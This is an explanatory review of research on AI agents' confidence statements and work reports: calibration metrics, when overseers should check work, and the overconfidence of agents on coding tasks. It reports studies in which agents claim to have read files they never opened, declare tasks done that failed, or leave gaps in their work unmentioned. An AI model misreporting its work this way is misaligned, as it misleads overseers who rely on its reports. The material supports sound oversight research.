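# Whether AI disclosures of uncertainty and limitations help or mislead overseers

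## What AI systems disclose and what overseers decide

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and then reports on what it did. The overseer, usually a person but sometimes a second AI system standing in for one, decides what happens to the work. Overseers rarely watch every step, so they depend on the agent's disclosures, which are its statements about how sure it is, what it left undone and where it may be wrong. AI developers and researchers recommend disclosures as a safeguard, but whether they protect anyone depends on what overseers do after reading them.

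Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change how an online shop applies discounts. The agent edits four files, runs the existing tests and hands over the change with a summary that ends, "I did not test the payment path." The developer can accept the change and release it, check it (for instance, by placing a trial order on a copy of the shop), or reject it and write the change herself. The note identifies where a fault could be and makes a trial payment the obvious check. It may also lead her to worry less about everything else, because she assumes that an agent candid about one gap would have mentioned any others.

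In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from developers' sessions with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding program OpenCode and tested it against a mock client, a stand-in for the real one. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should "start normally", but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the mock result and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." They propose this wording but have not tested how such wording affects what recipients decide.

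### Five kinds of disclosure

The most direct disclosure is a statement of confidence in an output, either as a number ("I am 80% sure this fixes the bug") or as a hedge, wording that marks the output as uncertain ("I think this fixes it"). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes stated confidence from the probabilities a model assigns internally to its words, and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. These signals can conflict, and an overseer normally sees only the text. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) prefers conversational hedges to percentages unless someone asks for numbers. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer.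 Under this ranking, hedging improves the outcome when the answer is wrong and worsens it slightly when the answer is right.

A specific caveat identifies something that could be wrong with an answer, such as an assumption that prices include tax. Without one, people may not notice the weakness. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people used a web-browsing agent to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six noticed. A one-line caveat beside the answer would have disclosed the estimate to all six.

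The note about the payment path reports what the agent did and did not do, so an overseer can compare it with the log of commands and file changes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) applies this comparison to coding agents, counting runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without having run any, or executes a destructive command and never mentions it. An overseer cannot check a statement of 80% confidence this way, because a single failure is consistent with it. Reviewers want information about what the agent did. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), people who review AI-proposed code changes are often unsure whether the testing was adequate. Model developers also ask for this kind of disclosure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's aims for its Claude models,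 asks Claude to make clear any way in which it is falling short on a task it has agreed to help with. OpenAI considers it lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding.

An agent, or the company that runs it, can also disclose a conflict of interest. A shopping agent might disclose that its operator earns a commission on some of the products it recommends. By default, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue, without disclosure and consent, goals that would materially shape their output.

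The last type of disclosure is the generic disclaimer, a fixed notice such as "AI can make mistakes". The notice is true, but it appears with right and wrong outputs alike, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same complaint about a model that hedges on every response. Anthropic lists excessive warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful".

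### Why research on human advisors matters here

Doctors, brokers and other advisors have long had to disclose their conflicts of interest, which are incentives to give advice that isn't best for the client. In principle, the client then discounts the advice, and the advisor, expecting this, has a reason to avoid the conflict. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reviewed experiments in which disclosure made both parties behave worse. Some advisors exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Disclosure can also make biased advice feel more acceptable to the advisor, because the client has been warned. Clients discounted the advice too little, and some felt pressure to follow advice they trusted less, because refusing it would suggest the advisor was corrupt. If AI disclosures have similar effects, the developer could be worse off with the note about the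 payment path than without it.

Uncertainty is very different from a conflict of interest, however, because it limits what the advisor knows, while a conflict is a reason to distrust the advisor's aims. Bias from a conflict usually has a direction. An agent that earns its operator money on each sale will lean towards buying, and the client can correct for that or ask someone with no stake. Uncertainty need not lean either way, and the developer can run a trial payment without suspecting the agent of anything. Some uncertainty does not reflect a gap in the agent's knowledge. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, so the family's question had no single answer until someone chose the days. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish this irreducible uncertainty from ignorance, which more information could reduce.

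A finding about disclosed conflicts of interest can't be assumed to apply to hedges without separate evidence, though the two can overlap. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model trained to score well does better by guessing. An agent trained this way may understate its doubts for reasons that resemble an incentive.

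### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. If a calibrated agent is 80% confident in each of fifty changes, forty of them should work. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones by being higher for the correct ones. An agent can have either property without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to believe.

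The table compares three imaginary agents. Each delivers 100 changes, of which 70 work.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Changes that work | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on 70 changes, 85% on 30 | 70 of 70, 0 of 30 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| C | 90% on 60 changes, 40% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0 | 0.79 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. One sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

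$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of outputs in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of outputs, acc is the share correct and conf is the average confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect. Agent B's confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 on 70 changes and by 0.85 on the other 30, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

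Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect output at random and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counting as half a win,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

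where $s^{+}$ is the confidence on the correct output and $s^{-}$ the confidence on the incorrect one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Agent C's outputs form 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The bet wins on 1,296 of them and ties on 708, which gives 0.79.

Neither ECE nor AUROC is safe to rely on alone. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that ECE can be zero even when confidence ranks answers no better than chance, as with agent A. ECE also varies with the number of bins, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that it can be misleadingly low where accuracy is high. An agent that is right 95 times in 100 and always states 99% has an ECE of only 0.04, yet it gives no warning of any of its five errors. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences,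 so an agent could subtract 50 points from every figure and keep the same score. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. Lower is better, and agent A scores 0.21, B 0.22 and C 0.15.

Hedges and specific caveats do not include a number. The comparable property for them is targeting, which means that they appear on wrong outputs and not on correct ones.

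### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong, $L$ the cost of accepting a wrong output and $c$ the cost of checking. The overseer should check rather than accept when

$$p\times L>c$$

A 5% chance of a payment fault that would cost $2,000 justifies any check cheaper than $100.

Rejecting work that was right causes a loss $R$. If a check reliably shows whether the work is right, checking is better than rejecting when $(1-p)\times R>c$. The overseer should therefore accept when $p$ is below $c/L$, reject when it is above $1-c/R$, and check in between. Doctors have used the same structure for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities of disease that divide patients into those to leave untreated, those to test and those to treat without testing. As $c$ rises, the range in which checking is best narrows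 and eventually disappears, leaving the overseer to accept or reject on the report alone.

The three imaginary agents show why the quality of the confidence figures matters to this rule. Suppose the overseer can only check or accept each change, and that a check counts as a loss of 1 unit and an accepted error as a loss of 5. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 20%. Agent A's confidence implies a 30% chance of error on everything, so the overseer checks all 100 changes, for a loss of 100. With agent C, she accepts the 60 changes marked 90% and checks the other 40. Six errors slip through, for a total loss of 70. Agent B's figures separate correct changes from faulty ones perfectly, but an overseer who takes them at face value sees error risks of 5% and 15%, checks nothing and accepts all 30 faulty changes, for a loss of 150. If she had learned from experience that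 the changes B marks 85% are wrong, she could have caught every error by checking only those 30, for a loss of 30.

Real checks miss some errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who delegates a task to AI and chooses how hard to verify the result. The gain from verifying is the probability of an AI error, times the probability that the check finds it, times the value of finding it. That value is less than $L$ because the worker must then redo the task and may fail. They also count the worker's losses separately from the institution's. A reviewer who spends her own time checking, while her employer bears most of the loss from a fault, can rationally skip a check that her employer would have wanted.

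Different kinds of disclosure affect different terms in the rule. Stated confidence changes the overseer's estimate of $p$. A specific caveat or a list of untested parts can also change $p$, but it lowers $c$ too, because she knows where to look. The reduction in $c$ may matter a good deal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which treats skimming an agent's changes as a cost-benefit decision, describes research in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. A generic disclaimer changes neither $p$ nor $c$ for an overseer who already knows the agent's average error rate.

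### What counts as help

A disclosure helps if overseers who receive it accept fewer wrong outputs than they would have without it, and if the errors avoided, valued at $L$ each, outweigh the right outputs discarded, valued at $R$ each, plus the extra checking. At the costs above, $2,000 for an accepted fault and $200 for a discarded good change, avoiding six faults would justify losing up to 60 good changes if checking time stayed the same. The developer's note helps if it prompts a trial payment that exposes a fault, but not if she runs the trial payment, finds nothing, and accepts an error in refund code that she would otherwise have read.

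Overseers' trust in the agent is weaker evidence of whether disclosures help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, which is close to a set of specific caveats. Their twelve participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the older display. The sample is too small to settle the size of these effects, but a survey of confidence alone would have made the new interface look like a success. A fall in trust is just as ambiguous. A warning that makes developers warier of every change will lead them to reject good changes along with bad ones. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe advisees who trusted advice less once they knew of the adviser's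 conflict of interest, yet followed it more often.

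## How well stated confidence tracks correctness

An overseer deciding whether to check an agent's work must estimate the chance that it is wrong, often from the agent's own statements alone. Studies from 2026 find that these statements match the model's internal signals only loosely and usually overstate the chance of success. On long tasks, stated confidence can be barely higher when the work succeeds than when it fails.

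### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. This probability measures how strongly the model favours that letter over other continuations, which may not match how often the model is right. This method works badly for free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among them. Overseers of commercial systems usually cannot see token probabilities.

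One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it whether its own answer is true and read the probability it assigns to the token "True". *Not One Belief* (2026) tested this measure in conversations. It generally scored correct answers above incorrect ones, but it barely changed when the question came up again or the other party agreed, and changed mainly in response to contradiction.

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. One puts the same question to the model $K$ more times and counts how many of the new responses contradict the original:

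$$\mathrm{conf}(s)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[R_k\ \text{contradicts}\ s\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is a sentence in the original answer, $R_k$ is the $k$-th new response, and the bracket equals 1 if the two conflict and 0 if they don't. If three of ten new responses contradict the sentence, its confidence is 0.7. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Both measure consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. Both also take a lot of compute for agents, which must redo the whole task for each extra sample.

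The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This works with any system, but the number is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training on human writing teaches a model how people express confidence but gives it no record of how often they were right.

Finally, an overseer can read the hedges the model uses unprompted, such as "probably" or "I think", but these don't correspond to fixed levels of confidence. A sentence without a hedge is also ambiguous, since the model may have had strong support for it or may have written it in its usual assertive style.

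### Why the wording departs from the internal signal

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, ranging from grammar to general knowledge, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen answer averaged 0.135 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). When ratings and probabilities were averaged for each task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48, so comparing averages would overstate how well a rating predicts the probability of any single answer.

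Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model rates nearly everything 8, 9 or 10, many different internal probabilities get the same rating, and a reader cannot recover the differences. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make stated confidence less reliable. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in base models. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, reinforcement learning can degrade calibration further.

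Token probabilities are often miscalibrated too, so the low correlation does not show that stated confidence is always at fault. Stated confidence also carries some useful information. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

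A model's hedging words could be informative even if it used them differently from people, as long as it used them consistently. An overseer could learn, for example, that this model's "perhaps" means 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. Their prompt told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, so the models chose which hedges to use but did not fully choose when to use them. For each hedge, Liu and Cohan averaged the confidence, measured by repeated sampling, of the sentences that contained it.

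Within one dataset, these averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, a hedge's average differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on sentences from a different dataset. Different hedges, such as "possibly" and "likely", also had similar averages. Most models ranked their hedges similarly across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation across datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. An overseer can therefore learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

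These gaps could arise because the model has no good estimate to report or because it words a good estimate badly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the wording alone by supplying the estimate. They gave nine models 100 probabilities sampled from an imaginary forecast, such as one for a flood, and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Scores could range from 0 to 1 and were higher when a model matched stronger phrases to larger numbers and used the whole scale. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 on certainty. Most answers were middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Stating the relevant statistics in the prompt did not improve any model's score, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute the problem to the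 wording step.

The certainty result is less firm than the likelihood result. When the researchers scored certainty against the variance of the forecast instead of the notional sample size behind it, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations of at most about seven percentage points, so there was less reason to use the whole certainty scale than the scoring method assumes.

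### How the question changes the answer

Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before their questions. All three raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities. Instructing the model to report its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found that models could assess the same piece of work differently under two versions of a question. They asked models to write code that predicts which children reported to a child-welfare hotline will be reported again. The code was meant to help staff decide which cases to investigate. In the past records, some families received services after an investigation, which lowered their risk, so code that learns from all the records will rate similar children as safer than they would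 be without help. One remedy is to train only on cases that were not investigated.

After each of 1,260 responses from six models, the researchers asked the same model how confident it was that its choice of training records avoided this distortion. One version of the question asked for a percentage and the other for a category, from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Both offered "N/A" for code that made no attempt to avoid the problem. In 331 cases the model answered "N/A" to the percentage question but chose a confidence category in the other version, and in four cases the reverse happened. The two versions also worded the "N/A" option differently, so the choice between numbers and categories may not fully explain the mismatch. Either way, in about a quarter of cases, the wording of the question determined whether the model told overseers that it had not tried to solve the problem.

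The answers to the percentage question were informative. Models answered "N/A" for 306 of the 410 responses whose code had the flaw and for only 104 of the 830 whose code did not. However, the question described the flaw, so an overseer who knew enough to ask it could probably find the answer by checking which records the code uses.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Recent models remain overconfident on hard questions. Scale AI asks models how confident they are in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. It then computes a calibration error similar to ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In its February 2026 figures, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 45.9% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4%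 correctly with an error of 46. Mistakes in the answer key may inflate these calibration errors. One outside review suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

A model that is well calibrated on easy tasks may be poorly calibrated on harder ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a simple chart-reading quiz. The model stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. As an agent searching a folder of financial documents, it was right 82.9% of the time, and Sánchez writes that models in this task stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The audit is small, and Sánchez found that several of its conclusions were sensitive to the automated grader.

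Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that overseers of multi-step tasks care whether the whole attempt succeeds, and that whether a single step is "correct" is often undefined because several next actions may be acceptable. High confidence in each step also does not imply high confidence in the whole task. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds only about 60% of the time. Its chances are better if it can notice and repair mistakes.

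Hathidara asked a small agent, built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its confidence that the attempt would succeed. Its stated confidence was about as good as a coin flip at telling steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 in a household simulation, 0.58 in a text adventure and 0.46 in a mock online shop. The agent's token probabilities predicted success better in all three settings. Training raised the AUROCs for stated confidence to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three settings, so high confidence may partly have reflected how far along an attempt was.

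Larger models have been little better at estimating their own correctness on software tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real codebases. A fresh copy of the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC | ECE |
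|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The reviewing copy could read the code but not run it, so an agent that has tested its own change may have better evidence. Developers have also since replaced each of these models. Still, the study shows how seeing finished work can reassure a reviewer without good reason. In one task on the web browser qutebrowser, where the change failed, a copy that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, while a copy that saw the completed change estimated 82%.

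Asking for confidence estimates partway through a task did not reliably help. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar weakness in long web searches. Halfway through, agents stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time, and their early confidence weakly predicted which searches would fail.

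The evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence helps rank outputs by reliability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate across three ways of asking for it, but reported that it was useful for ranking. Overconfidence thus occurs in agent work as well as question answering, but how well confidence ranks outputs has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

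### What rescaling can and cannot mend

When confidence is too high throughout, an overseer with a record of past results can correct it. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a curve that turns each stated confidence $s$ into a new one:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},\qquad a>0$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ come from tasks whose outcomes are already known. If changes marked 90% have worked half the time, the curve maps 90% to about 50%. This correction would work for agent B in the earlier example, whose confidence was too high but ranked its changes perfectly.

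Rescaling cannot help when confidence fails to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, because the curve always rises and so keeps the outputs in the same order. The AUROC therefore stays the same. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), a similar correction called temperature scaling cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.386 to 0.154 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but left its AUROC at 0.794.

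Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, which is close to perfect calibration. But because the AUROC was 0.58, the scaling mostly pulled every estimate towards the average success rate of 35%, which gives an overseer little help in choosing which changes to check.

Separating good changes from bad ones more accurately requires new information. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad changes, which rescaling could have done with less computation. For Claude, estimates fell by 16 points on changes that failed and 8 points on changes that worked, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. In one case, the copy told to search for bugs found that a new data field would never reach the output and gave 25%, where the ordinary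 reviewer had given 85%. With only 100 tasks, the difference for Claude could be due to chance.

Errors that come with no warning are the hardest to catch. In Zhang and Coston's study, a healthcare version of the task asked for a predictive model of patients' costs, although some past patients had been in a care programme that may have changed their costs. Five AI models available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 150 responses without guidance. Three handled the problem correctly, and 60 mentioned it but did not fix it in the code. The other 87 neither fixed nor mentioned it, so an overseer reading them would have found no hint of it. The request did not say explicitly that the prediction should be for patients outside the programme, and a model may have internal signals that never appear in its text.

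Rescaling would lower confidence in such outputs only by also lowering it in sound outputs with the same stated figure. Repeated sampling can fail too. On the child-welfare task without guidance, GPT-5 nano made the mistake in all 30 responses and mentioned it in none, so their agreement would have seemed like a reason for confidence. Information from outside the model worked much better. When the request included an explanation of how past decisions might have affected the outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the five newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses across child welfare, healthcare and employment.

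## Whether agents' reports match the work they did

A developer who hands a task to a coding agent and comes back later usually starts with the agent's final message, and may read nothing else. Agents that resume the work in a new session rely on the same message, so a false claim that the first reader misses may never be checked again, as Yang and colleagues point out. Overseers have other evidence, but they can still miss errors when they use it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people miss small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps. Some of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct.

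Agents' reports leave out most of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the report alone recovered about a fifth of the log. Both figures were much the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so the amount a report left out did not indicate which sessions would need it.

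This section covers two kinds of reporting failure. An overclaim is a report that work was done when the agent's own record shows it was not. In an omission, the agent leaves a gap in its work unmentioned but does not explicitly deny it. Every summary leaves things out, and most of what it leaves out is harmless.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench from five long but feasible review tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two involve vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The researchers planted one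 to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. They did not break any tools or pressure the agents to cut corners, and they asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line programs, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

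To measure reading, a script searched everything the agent's tools returned for lines that appear in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one such line had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helpers it can delegate to). Runs that touched every file received the verdict "all files touched". For the other runs, an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's report alongside the list of untouched files. It chose "admission" if the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete, "overclaim" if the agent said it had fully read files it had never opened, and "omission" if the agent did neither.

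Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs were misleading, meaning they ended in an overclaim or an omission. The table covers only the incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
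| GPT-5.6 sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |

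Most models falsely claimed to have done work more often than they left a gap unmentioned. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted a gap or denied it. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6 terra mostly left gaps unmentioned. In one release check, terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it. An overseer can disprove a false claim of having read everything by finding one unopened file in the log, but terra's report contained no false statement to disprove.

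Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents that left the gap out of their reports missed 42.0%. Those that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. An admission is therefore not evidence of a better review, though the overseer can take it as a warning that defects may remain. Whether agents reported a defect depended on what they had read. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% otherwise.

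In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents for six of the models. Requiring subagents rather than prohibiting them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to 30.5%. Reports admitting that the review was incomplete fell much more sharply, from 66 to 12, so 93.8% of the reviews that were still incomplete had a misleading report.

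These rates come from demanding tasks and should not be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and chose large, nested folders because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their measure of reading is also lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines, so some of those reports may have overstated the review too. The AI judge gave the same verdict eight times out of eight on 91.1% of incomplete runs, and most of its disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which both count as misleading. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the judge came from the same developer as three of the models it judged.

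Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because graders cannot always tell whether the work is finished or only claimed to be. They did not test this explanation. One proposed remedy is the confession, a separate report that training rewards only for honesty.

### False claims in developers' sessions

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary development work by sampling sessions at random from SWE-chat. They took one report from each session and compared its claims with the conversation and tool records that came before it. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels. They found at least one unfaithful (false or unsupported) claim in 37.24% of the reports, and three or more in 57 reports. They did not call a report unfaithful merely because the agent had skipped a test, so the 37.24% figure largely leaves out silent gaps, which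 made up about a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
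| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silent playback without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of an older version |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. For example, the agent that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes correctly, and 225 tests had passed. A developer who treats passing tests as proof would have accepted its report, even though the changes never reached the right repository.

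After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took 4.3 more user turns on average. The agent's recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57, and exceeded 32 minutes in one case in ten. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so it can't be used to estimate the effects of unnoticed ones.

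Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare reports with records automatically. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and looks for evidence on each in the records from before the report. The four categories guide the comparison. For example, FaithDetector checks a claim of success against what the agent's work established, and checks whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, quoting the evidence and giving its reasons.

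On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra, given the same material and a simple prompt to look for unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. Of the two methods, only FaithDetector caught the mismatch. FaithDetector also raised some needless alarms, such as when an agent said that an installation had created a file that such installations normally create. Yang and colleagues warn that their own labels may share errors with the detector, which would make its scores too high.

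FaithDetector starts from the claims in a report, so it has little to check when the agent never mentions a gap. It also depends on accurate records.

### When tools hide their own limits

An agent's only evidence of what a tool did is the text the tool returns. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 historical documents. The archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and did not indicate that there were more.

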